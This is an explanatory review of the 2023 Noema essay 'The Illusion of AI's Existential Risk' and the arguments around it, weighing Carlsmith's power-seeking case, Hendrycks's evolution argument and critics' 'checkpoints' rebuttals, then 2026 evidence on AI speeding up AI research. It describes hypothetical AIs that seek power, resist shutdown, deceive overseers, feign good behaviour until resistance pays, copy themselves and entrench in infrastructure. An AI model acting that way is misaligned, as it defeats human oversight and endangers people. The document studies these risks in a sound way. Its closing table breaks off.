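# "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk": the 2023 Noema essay, its critics and how it reads now

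## The extinction statement and the arguments behind it

Noema magazine published the essay *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* on 18 July 2023. Its four authors, all AI researchers, argue that a runaway superintelligent machine is extremely unlikely to drive humanity extinct, and that making this prospect a global priority would distract from harms AI already causes. They were answering a one-sentence public statement that many of the best-known people in their field had signed seven weeks earlier. A shorter version appeared in The Economist.

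Blake Richards taught computer science and neuroscience at McGill University in Montreal. Guillaume Lajoie taught mathematics and statistics at the Université de Montréal, and Dhanya Sridhar taught computer science there. All three belonged to Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, whose name is second on the statement. The fourth author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice president at Google, where several senior executives had also signed it.

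An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future; in the essay, the term means extinction. A rogue AI is a system that pursues its own goals against human interests, as opposed to a tool that people misuse. Richards and colleagues use a working definition of superintelligence as an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, and they accept only for the sake of argument that such an AI is possible.

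### One sentence, many signatures

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the extinction statement, titled *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In the preamble, the organisers explain that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts share that concern.

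The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Google's James Manyika also signed. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for action on both immediate problems, such as misinformation, and the threat to human existence.

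The Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, had called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including Bengio's, which Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The extinction statement contains no explanation of how AI might kill everyone and no estimate of how likely that is. Because it was so short, people with different reasons could sign it, and critics had to choose which reasons to attack. Richards and colleagues quote the statement and mention the pause letter, but they do not name Bengio or Hinton.

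### What Hinton and Bengio were warning of

Hinton resigned from a senior role at Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the possibility that future AI systems could wipe out humanity, according to the article *Can Humanity Survive AI*. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) quotes his best-known remarks from this time, in which he saw no "good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence" and found it conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". In these remarks he worries that humans could fail to control AI and be succeeded by it, but he doesn't describe how this would happen.

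Bengio described how AI could become dangerous in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of 22 May 2023 on which Hinton gave comments. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level intelligence are possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what all the copies had learned and read most of the internet. Bengio infers that someone could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own goals, and that it would be potentially rogue unless those goals guaranteed human well-being. In his example, an AI asked to fix climate change produces a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle to the fix.

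Bengio acknowledges that these claims are about what could happen, and that a rogue AI being possible doesn't mean someone will build one. His argument therefore depends on how one might come about. The simplest route, in his view, is that a "genocidal human" deliberately builds one once the method is public. It could also happen by accident, if a company or an army gives a system more autonomy to beat its rivals and the system adopts a harmful subgoal, or if competition gradually selects for more autonomous and deceptive systems. Bengio's category is wider than the essay's, because he counts a machine that someone has ordered to destroy humanity as rogue, whereas "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" would class much of that danger as misuse.

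Bengio wrote that systems able to escape human control did not exist and that language models had little or no agency. He nonetheless wanted a ban on giving autonomy to powerful systems, such as those beyond GPT-4. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) wrote that superhuman capabilities might be a few years or decades away, and that he would like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. Some colleagues already regarded the whole subject as a distraction, an objection he took up again in 2024. After the essay appeared, he and Hinton restated their concerns in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), with a larger group that included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

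### The power-seeking argument

Bengio's harmful subgoals are part of the older power-seeking argument, which holds that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and so may disempower people. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument premise by premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His version does not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

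The problem starts with training, which amounts to a search for a model that scores well on some measurable behaviour. Developers do not write a goal into the model and check it, and they neither directly control nor understand the objectives of the model they find. It can score well while pursuing a slightly different goal from the one they intended. Bengio compares this with corporations. Society wants useful goods but instructs firms to maximise profit within the law, and some firms pollute and pay the fine.

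Most such errors would be ordinary accidents. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs the electricity supply for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts one of them off in certain storms. This could hurt people, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The threat could become that serious if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to take back control of the grid.

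Carlsmith expects misaligned systems (those whose objectives differ from what their designers intended) to drift towards this second kind of behaviour if they can plan and understand how the world works. His reason is that power helps with nearly every objective, "almost by definition". An agent cannot pursue its goal if it no longer exists or if somebody has rewritten that goal. More money, more computing power and better technology usually help too. Agents with very different final goals therefore end up wanting many of the same means, which is called instrumental convergence.

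Carlsmith's example from a real system is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simple AIs. The rewards depended only on hiding and finding, but both teams learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb in. Carlsmith grants that this is a toy case, and the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

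The last step in the argument is that people might lose. A capable agent would actively try to spread, unlike radiation from a nuclear accident, which is already hard to contain. It could copy itself, raise money, mislead its overseers, or behave well for years after release until resistance looked worth the risk. Some writers support this step by comparing people to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls that comparison "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are smarter than mice but never ruled them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AIs they build.

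Carlsmith also answers the objection that many intelligent humans show no desire for power. He replies that most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He thinks they are held back mostly by effort, law and conscience. He is less sure whether training might produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power, even where it would serve their goals. He calls this "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to keep overlooking something it was able to see, but he does not rule it out. He lists instrumental convergence among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

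To put a number on all this, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AIs that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
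| Making versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making versions that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the doubt comes from the two premises that Carlsmith put at 40%. On the third premise, he thought that ordinary testing would expose many faults and that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth, he saw a very big gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. He also expected "a good number of warning shots" before a failure on even the smaller scale. His 5% therefore already allows for people noticing trouble and reacting,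 which the essay relies on when it discusses checkpoints.

Carlsmith's first premise requires only systems that excel at some tasks that bring power, which is less than superintelligence. His conclusion is also broader than extinction. He counts people who survive with no say over their future as victims of the catastrophe, so the 5% is not his probability that everyone dies.

Carlsmith was unsure of the figure. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The estimate could be too low, because multiplying through a long chain of premises can shrink the result artificially and a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. It could also be too high, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised the estimate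 to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written as he left to help design the character of Anthropic's AI models, gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. That figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't calculated from the six premises, so it shows that he was still worried but not how much his worry had grown.

### The argument from evolution

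Hendrycks's March 2023 paper is the fullest statement from that time of a separate argument, which holds that the danger comes from competition among many AIs, even if no single system plans a takeover. Hendrycks thinks a lone, nearly all-powerful AI escaping from a laboratory is unlikely.

Natural selection can happen without genes. It requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI easily meets these conditions because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones or copy their rivals, and drop the ones that do not sell. Web browsers have evolved in a similar way.

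Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where z is the trait, w is how successfully its bearer spreads, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is selection: a trait gains ground if its bearers tend to spread more than others do. The remaining term covers changes that creep in between one version and the next. Nothing in the equation settles which traits those will be. To get from "AIs will evolve" to "AIs will evolve against us", Hendrycks has to show that selfish systems spread better.

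He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, helps spread its own genes without intending to. The main reason to expect selfishness in AI is that constraints cost money. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so a firm using the first may outcompete a firm using the second. Agents that are hard to switch off, because a company or a power grid has come to depend on them, will outlast others. Careful developers do not solve the problem, since less careful ones can take their customers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, gives the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and moved to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money to compete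 with better-funded rivals.

Hendrycks argues that humans would fare badly in such a contest. He conservatively estimates that computer hardware is a million times as fast as neurons, so a machine could do the equivalent of 11 days' thinking in one second. He also argues that humans decide the fate of tigers and gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than humans may disempower them "like animals before us".

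Hendrycks makes a stronger case that selection will shape AIs than that it will make them selfish. Buyers and developers choose which AIs spread, and he puts usefulness to the user first among the traits they will favour. He adds that seeming useful can work just as well, which is a fair point where people cannot check the results. The outcome then depends on how well people can check, and on whether governments restrain the race. Hendrycks accepts this in part. He proposes regulation and other institutions to counter the pressure, and allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop it.

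Richards and colleagues most directly attack the appeal to evolution, as a misreading of biology, though they attribute it only to unnamed "discussions about AI's existential risk". Carlsmith argues that power is useful to any agent with a goal, which would hold even if every species on Earth had evolved to cooperate. He had already answered the objection that humans crave power only because of evolution, explaining in a footnote that he was not reasoning from human nature to machines.

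## The essay's case against making extinction a priority

Richards and colleagues begin by asking what would have to happen for a rogue superintelligence to become a realistic threat to human survival, and so deserve to be a global priority. They look for the answer in how species have died out because, they say, people who warn of extinction often assume that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and expect a machine cleverer than humans to do the same.

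### Species form a web

The authors accept that humans have driven less intelligent species extinct, but they know of no other animal that has. They also point to cases in which less intelligent species contributed to the extinction of more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

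The authors think it is a mistake to imagine species on a ladder, the old "Great Chain of Being", with humans on the top rung until something smarter climbs past them. Species form a web in which each depends on others. When biologists speak of dominance among animals, they usually mean relations between members of one species. The authors suspect that the picture of evolution as a war between selfish species comes from our history as primates and from patriarchal assumptions. Natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species, including mutualism, a relationship that benefits both.

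The Devonian plants show that a species can destroy others without being intelligent. Intelligence could still be dangerous, and the human cases suggest it can help one species destroy another. But the plant example does establish that being smarter doesn't lead directly to being lethal, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the killing would happen.

### Competition, hunting and a changed environment

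Most extinctions follow a change in the environment. When one species drives another extinct, the authors find that it does so by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming the other species, or altering the climate or habitat that species needs. They argue that AI does none of these things.

The authors argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and that it cannot physically hunt anyone. It could kill huge numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such weapons first. The authors call this a checkpoint, a visible step on the way to catastrophe at which people could intervene. If governments were building such weapons, the authors would want everyone "ringing alarm bells". They add that a weapon run by a fairly stupid AI might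 be just as dangerous as one run by a more intelligent AI.

"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" compares AI's carbon emissions in 2023 with those of the rest of the economy. Training and running AI produced a minuscule share of the computing sector's emissions, while construction and transport together produced more than a third of all emissions. The essay expects AI to become more efficient, and notes that developers need to run the most energy-intensive stage of training only once for a model that can then do many jobs. It argues that AI's footprint could grow, but only if people kept building data centres, which is another checkpoint.

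The obvious objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't need hands if it could persuade people to build the power plants or fire the weapons. The authors answer that the best protection is to tackle manipulation that already happens, such as AI scams, and people's readiness to believe a chatbot's fluent falsehoods. Organisations already train staff and write software to stop phishing, and could do the same for manipulation by AI. Guessing at a superintelligence's tactics might be interesting, but it wouldn't give regulators anything concrete to do.

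This is reasonable advice about where to start, but it doesn't settle the objection that defences built against today's scammers might not hold against a far better persuader. The authors accordingly draw a careful conclusion, that AI "acting on its own" cannot cause human extinction in any of the ways extinctions have happened in the past. This conclusion doesn't cover an AI that acted through people or in a new way.

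### Why a superintelligence would need people

Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. Computers depend on mines, shipping, the metals trade, power plants, chip factories, construction crews and undersea cables, and people run all of them. They compare this with humanity's dependence on plants for oxygen. A superintelligence would presumably notice its dependence and protect people, so they think mutualism is far more likely than competition.

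They wrote that this argument would fail if machines ran every one of those industries, including the logistics that connect them. A superintelligent AI could then perhaps decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources, and kill them. They expected such complete automation to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, because it would take robots as well as software, and robotics was advancing much more slowly. Software benefits from exponentially growing computing power, near-instant copying and automated optimisation, while mines and factories do not. They therefore expected full automation of the economy to take a long time, with every major step serving as a checkpoint.

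This reasoning partly resembles Carlsmith's power-seeking argument, in which he expects a capable agent to protect whatever it needs to carry on. The four authors add that AI needs people for now, and infer that it would preserve humanity. But an AI could preserve humanity without leaving it in charge, for example by looking after its miners and engineers while giving them no say in anything. The essay's argument doesn't cover this outcome, though Carlsmith's does.

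### Pascal's wager

Even if the danger is remote, people might still have a duty to future generations to guard against it. The authors call this an AI version of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is the rational choice because the alternative might be eternal damnation. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, the importance of a risk is its probability multiplied by its cost:

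importance = p × C

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying that loss by any probability above zero still gives infinity. Extinction then outranks every risk that would leave some people alive, however improbable extinction is. The authors think this calculation is designed to end reasoned debate. Someone who took Pascal's original wager at face value would become a monk and give up on family, community and politics.

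In practice, people do not prioritize a threat simply because it could cause extinction. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, and asteroids have caused mass extinctions before, yet governments spend relatively little on deflecting them and concentrate on problems such as the move to clean energy. The authors think this is sensible because a strike is improbable and the money would have to be taken from other uses.

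The authors also argue from AI researchers' behaviour. They ask why researchers who really thought a superintelligence might plausibly kill everyone wouldn't want to stop all AI research at once, outlaw the specialised chips or even bomb the data centres. Even a milder version of the belief might justify controlling advanced AI as governments control nuclear weapons research. The authors suspect that most researchers want none of this, and infer that at some level these researchers think extinction is very unlikely or expect to see it coming.

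That inference is weak, because a researcher might refuse to bomb a data centre on moral grounds or because it wouldn't work. Some of the people the essay was answering, including Bengio, had also asked for restrictions. The comparison with Pascal is limited too, because it only defeats someone who argues from a tiny probability and an infinite loss. Carlsmith's estimate was already above 10%, and a risk that large is worrying even if the loss is finite. The authors therefore need the probability to be tiny, and for that they rely on what they have said about biology and the economy.

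Richards later objected to all such estimates, comparing them to a poll of palaeontologists about the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. With hardly any evidence, nobody knows the answer, and averaging the guesses would only make them look scientific. He called this "science theater". It is a fair criticism of Carlsmith's table, but it also counts against the essay's claim that the probability is extremely low, since that claim requires some insight into the probability too.

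### Attention that runs out

The essay's practical complaint is that focusing on extinction risk distracts from harms AI already causes and takes resources away from addressing them. Richards and colleagues list surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, lost jobs, weak cybersecurity and authoritarian governments' misuse of AI. They accept that those who call for action on extinction also want action on these problems, but they doubt that everything can be a priority at once. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws each year, funders have limited money and academics have limited time. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects.

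The essay's examples of how making extinction a priority could go wrong are mostly about regulation. A government that feared an AI spreading across networks beyond human control might restrict the open release of models and training data, which could make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. Requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about existential risk could take time away from checking whether their results are reproducible or their models amplify social biases.

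Talk of superintelligence might also make people too impressed by the AI they already have. Some systems could already pass for human over the phone, and the authors feared that users would take them for persons or believe they were all-knowing. In a later interview, the three Mila researchers said warnings about future models might also lead companies to overrate current ones and use them where they weren't good enough. The people who gave the warnings would then, in their view, share responsibility for the harm.

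The essay also argues that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true", because work on present problems also blocks the paths to extinction. Better defences against manipulation would help against both a scammer and a superintelligence, and keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command makes sense however clever the AI is. The essay concludes that dealing with probable harms may also prevent extinction, which it considers improbable.

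Scarcity alone can't produce that asymmetry, since time spent on biased mortgage software also takes time away from work on rogue AI. The asymmetry holds only if work on present-day harms covers most of what the extinction problem requires. The authors also say that some research on extinction risk brings immediate benefits, such as efforts to give AI systems a sense of ethics and to detect manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. Work on each problem therefore helps with the other, at least in part.

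### Concessions and a complaint about camps

The authors accept that extinction by AI, unlike hell, is a scientific possibility. They think AI could accidentally contribute to the deaths of millions, for example if somebody built it into an automated nuclear strike system, and that a flawed AI of modest intelligence is more likely to do so than a brilliant one. They illustrate this with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which simply follows instructions on a tape. They want research on extinction risk to continue, and they accept that talk of rogue AI might usefully draw politicians' attention to AI safety, although they fear it could backfire. They object only to ranking the risk alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

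The authors were also troubled by a growing split among researchers. "AI ethics" had come to mean people who study harms such as bias and surveillance, and "AI safety" people who worry about losing control of powerful systems. Leading figures in AI ethics had signed neither the extinction statement nor the pause letter, so both lacked their support and advice. The authors blamed the ethics side too, for often dismissing progress in AI altogether, which hindered a balanced discussion of its benefits. They found the hostility odd, since both groups want to reduce the risks, and said it also pushed aside perspectives from outside the two groups, such as indigenous ones. They assumed that most of those raising the alarm about extinction were sincere but had not thought about the side effects.

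### What "global priority" meant

In September 2023 Olivier Coutu, writing for people in AI safety, met Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar to find out why they objected so strongly. He published the interview on 26 October as *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023). The three said they sympathised with AI ethicists in many ways but were not ethicists themselves and might not speak for other critics.

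Much of the disagreement was about how high a priority extinction risk should be. Richards thought it was "great if someone is working on it", and did not object to conferences or funding bodies devoted to the risk. He took a global priority to mean something like global warming, with massive funding from every government, every researcher thinking about it and regulation built around it. That is a demanding reading of the statement, which says only "a global priority" but does put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards told Coutu he would have supported a statement that extinction from AI is something researchers need to consider.

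The three also complained that their opponents changed the subject. They preferred "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk", which they found too easy to stretch. Sridhar described people who began with an AI pursuing its own goals and then, partway through the argument, replaced it with a human organisation using a powerful AI. When Lajoie explained why extinction didn't greatly worry him, people would bring up other very bad outcomes and wrongly imply that he was denying those too. Bengio's broad definition of rogue AI shows how easily the two subjects mix.

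Sridhar feared that the open letters would draw people and money towards a small group focused on existential risk and away from the broader work of making AI do what people want, in which she included AI ethics. She thought the group was too mathematical and too focused on rogue AI relative to misuse. This surprised Coutu, who often saw organisations in that group call for governance of both.

For politicians, the three suggested policies that both camps could support:

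- require audits of AI systems
- require AI systems to be interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their results
- ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons

Sridhar contrasted the weapons ban with a pause in AI development. She thought the dangers of such weapons were much better understood, whereas experts disagreed about whether a pause would make anyone safer. Richards hoped that giving moderates on both sides more prominence would make cooperation easier. Coutu agreed that milder statements might attract broader support but warned that they might also achieve less.

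### What Agüera y Arcas has written since

Agüera y Arcas was not part of that interview, but he returned to the subject at length in *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera and MIT Press, 2025). He cites the Noema essay in the last chapter, *10 Evolutionary Transition*, and says it is more sensible to worry about an unfriendly superintelligence than a giant asteroid, because AI is developing so quickly, but he places the risk "nowhere near our known nuclear and climate risks". The essay had used asteroids to show how people treat improbable disasters, without saying whether an asteroid or an unfriendly superintelligence was more likely, so this rough ranking is not evidence that he changed his mind.

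He repeats the point about ladders and webs, and suggests that dominance hierarchies are a trick that helps "half-clever monkeys of the same species" avoid constant fights. In his view, AI agents are not rival apes, and they depend on people, wheat and cows even more than humans do. He adds a qualification missing from the essay, which is that asking whether AI is our boss is not necessarily absurd, as it would be with wheat, because AI can imitate every kind of human behaviour, including jealousy and the wish to control others.

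The largest addition is an attack on the idea that intelligence means maximising a single quantity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is an AI that a factory instructs to make as many paperclips as possible, and that ends up turning the Earth, people included, into paperclips. Agüera y Arcas grants that if intelligence really worked like that, the fear of extinction would be justified. He argues that it doesn't, because real choices can go round in a loop. Suppose someone prefers Y to X and Z to Y. If a number u measures how much they value each option, then

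u(X) < u(Y) < u(Z)

and they must prefer Z to X. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people sometimes prefer X. In one experiment he offered pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with a slightly worse chance of winning. People usually took the larger prize when the two gambles were close, but switched to the better odds when they compared the extremes. No single scale of value can produce that pattern. Agüera y Arcas concludes that intelligence is more like an ecology, in which many different actors model one another.

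This comes closer to addressing the power-seeking argument than anything in the essay, but it does not refute that argument. Carlsmith's agent needs goals that power would help it reach, but it could have several goals, or inconsistent ones, and still gain from staying switched on. Agüera y Arcas himself thinks continued existence is what successful organisms and companies have in common. He does say that AIs have no built-in drives, which he could use to answer Carlsmith, but he says it while discussing why AIs would not be consumers.

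In the 2023 essay, the four authors relied on slow progress in robotics, but in the book Agüera y Arcas writes that AIs are becoming agents in their own right and will "soon, with robot bodies" take on an enormous range of physical work. He discusses the effects on jobs and incomes but does not return to the argument that a superintelligence would need human labour. He still expects social and institutional friction to prevent any overnight change.

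He has a high opinion of AI's abilities despite his doubts about extinction. In the book he calls today's models intelligent by any reasonable definition and already general. In *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* (December 2025), he and Julien Crockett discussed how language models keep surprising scientists. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), a paper that draws on his book and on articles he wrote with Benjamin Bratton and James Evans, describes the intelligence explosion as already under way in groups of AI agents and in people working alongside them. The open question, according to the paper, is whether society will build institutions fit for it.

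## Would people see the danger coming and be able to stop it?

Richards and colleagues respond at length to the appeal to evolution but never address Carlsmith's power-seeking argument. Their claim of mutualism comes closest, because it also depends on what would be useful to the AI.

An AI that keeps people alive because it needs them has no reason to continue once it no longer needs them. The authors more or less accept this, since they allow that a superintelligence might find people superfluous if machines ran every industry it relied on. So the disagreement is about how long that automation would take, and what people would notice and do in the meantime.

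### How long the need lasts

As long as AI needs people to keep it running, that need rules out killing everyone. A machine that did so this year would have nobody to mine copper or repair power lines and would soon stop running, as any AI able to plan would see.

AI's need for people would protect them less than the authors suggest. An AI with a goal would benefit from ending its dependence on people early, because whoever runs the power plant can cut the power. It would have to do little, since companies already want to automate their mines and factories. It also wouldn't need everybody. The authors compare people's importance to AI with plants' importance to people, but needing oxygen only gives people a reason to keep enough plants, and they still clear forests.

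The authors' best answer is that AI would need people for a long time. An AI waiting for that need to end would have to hide its intentions for years, perhaps decades, while engineers kept testing, retraining and replacing it. Meanwhile, people would be openly automating one industry after another and could stop at any point. The authors only have to show that AI will need people long enough for them to discover its intentions, not that it will always need them.

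A Dartmouth undergraduate who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong thought the need was real but temporary. Humans nearly wiped out rhinos for their horns, without malice, and grizzly bears once lived where Los Angeles now stands. The student expected rival nations to give AI more and more authority over infrastructure to keep up with one another, and thought a patient AI could pretend to care about people the way an employee pretends to be devoted to a job.

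People never needed rhinos or bears, so what happened to those animals is a poor guide to a period in which the stronger side depends on the weaker. Horses are a closer comparison. People bred them in huge numbers to pull ploughs and carts, and kept far fewer once engines did the work. Horses didn't die out, partly because people are fond of them, and researchers who try to give AI good values hope it will care about people in a similar way.

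The student also wrote that the threat seems real whether full automation takes 15 years or 150. That may be true, but what people should do now depends heavily on how long it takes. Over 150 years, people could make mistakes with several generations of machines and correct them, while 15 years leaves time for only a few rounds of lawmaking and perhaps one treaty.

### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

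The most careful reply to the essay on this point comes from a group made up mostly of philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out what they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", and they treat the essay as its more elaborate version. Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. They reconstruct the argument like this:

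1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the AI at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint that people encounter, they have an opportunity to intervene.

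If the premises hold, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument to test it and do not endorse it. Some of the argument comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had advised simply not building a doomsday computer, and from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade and had asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the machines off.

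Even if every premise is true, it follows only that people could stop the danger, and they might not. To show that extinction is very unlikely, Richards and colleagues must also show that people would use at least one of their opportunities, which depends on politics and business as much as on technology.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and they doubt the later ones would work. A superintelligence could make money by trading on financial markets, and shape public opinion with persuasive posts or by impersonating people. It could also break into military networks through software flaws nobody else had found, so no government would have to give it weapons. People who tried to switch it off might find copies elsewhere, or find that it had embedded itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would wreck them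 too.

This objection assumes a very capable system. Swoboda and colleagues use Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" people in virtually every domain of interest, including persuasion. The essay's working definition requires less capability. A machine somewhat better than people at most things might well get caught moving money or copying itself, so the later checkpoints could still work against the first such systems, though probably not against much stronger ones.

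In these examples, the AI also still largely depends on people. It could buy copper with money made on the stock market, but only because miners dig the copper up. Swoboda and colleagues show that people might keep supplying the AI without realising what they were doing. That would make the checkpoints less reliable, but the AI would still need its suppliers alive.

Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His affiliation does not make the argument stronger or weaker.

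Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. It works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to make sure nobody does. The danger is hard to recognise because new models sometimes show abilities their developers didn't predict, tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations, and progress comes in jumps. If people don't recognise the danger, they can't reach a consensus about it, and a company that is making money then has every reason to play it down. As evidence, Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

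### What the authors expected in 2023

Two of the four authors, Richards and Lajoie, made rough forecasts in the interview of September 2023. Richards expected AI agents to come after the engineer Eric Drexler's AI services scenario, in which advanced AI consists of many narrow services instead of one agent pursuing goals. He also expected robotics to advance much more slowly than software, which might limit how much AI could learn from the physical world. Lajoie thought models would improve overall but keep failing at very specific tasks, and so would fall short of human robustness and generality for some time.

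The forecast about agents looks mostly wrong. The leading models of 2026 are general, and companies use them as agents for long tasks, including research on the next models. A small part of Drexler's picture still holds, because people mostly give these agents limited jobs and no single system runs everything.

Lajoie's forecast is harder to judge. Models have improved enormously, but much of the evidence of how fast comes from tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica warns that it is unclear how far that evidence applies to more complex real-world work. Lajoie's phrase "for some time" is also vague and could mean three years.

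Richards's argument about robots holds up better. People still dig the ore, run the chip factories, lay the cables and build the data centres, so the dependence that the essay describes is as real in December 2026 as it was in 2023. The most alarmed forecasters don't dispute this in the short run. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. He uses two milestones, AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and neither requires AI to do physical work such as mining copper.

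But slow robotics also poses a problem for the essay, which doesn't discuss it. If software advances much faster than robotics, superintelligence will arrive before mines and factories are automated. People would then face most of the essay's checkpoints with a superintelligence already in the world, perhaps advising them on whether to go ahead. The lag might also shrink, since designing robots and writing their software is partly cognitive work that a superintelligence would do well, though building the factories would still take time.

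Data centres are already a test of the checkpoint idea. The essay was right that people would do the building, and companies have since built a great many data centres, mostly for commercial reasons. This suggests that people pass a checkpoint easily when each step through it looks like ordinary business.

### Recognition: the speed-up at Anthropic

The essay's checkpoints are mostly physical, but the one that mattered most in 2026 was whether AI had begun to speed up research into better AI. If it had, superintelligence could arrive sooner than outsiders expected, and with less warning.

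Anthropic's safety policy already included a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to automation by AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or some other input.

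METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, sent staff to investigate from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewing around fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

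METR published the result on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The figures vary a good deal with the method:

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
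|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no great surprise |
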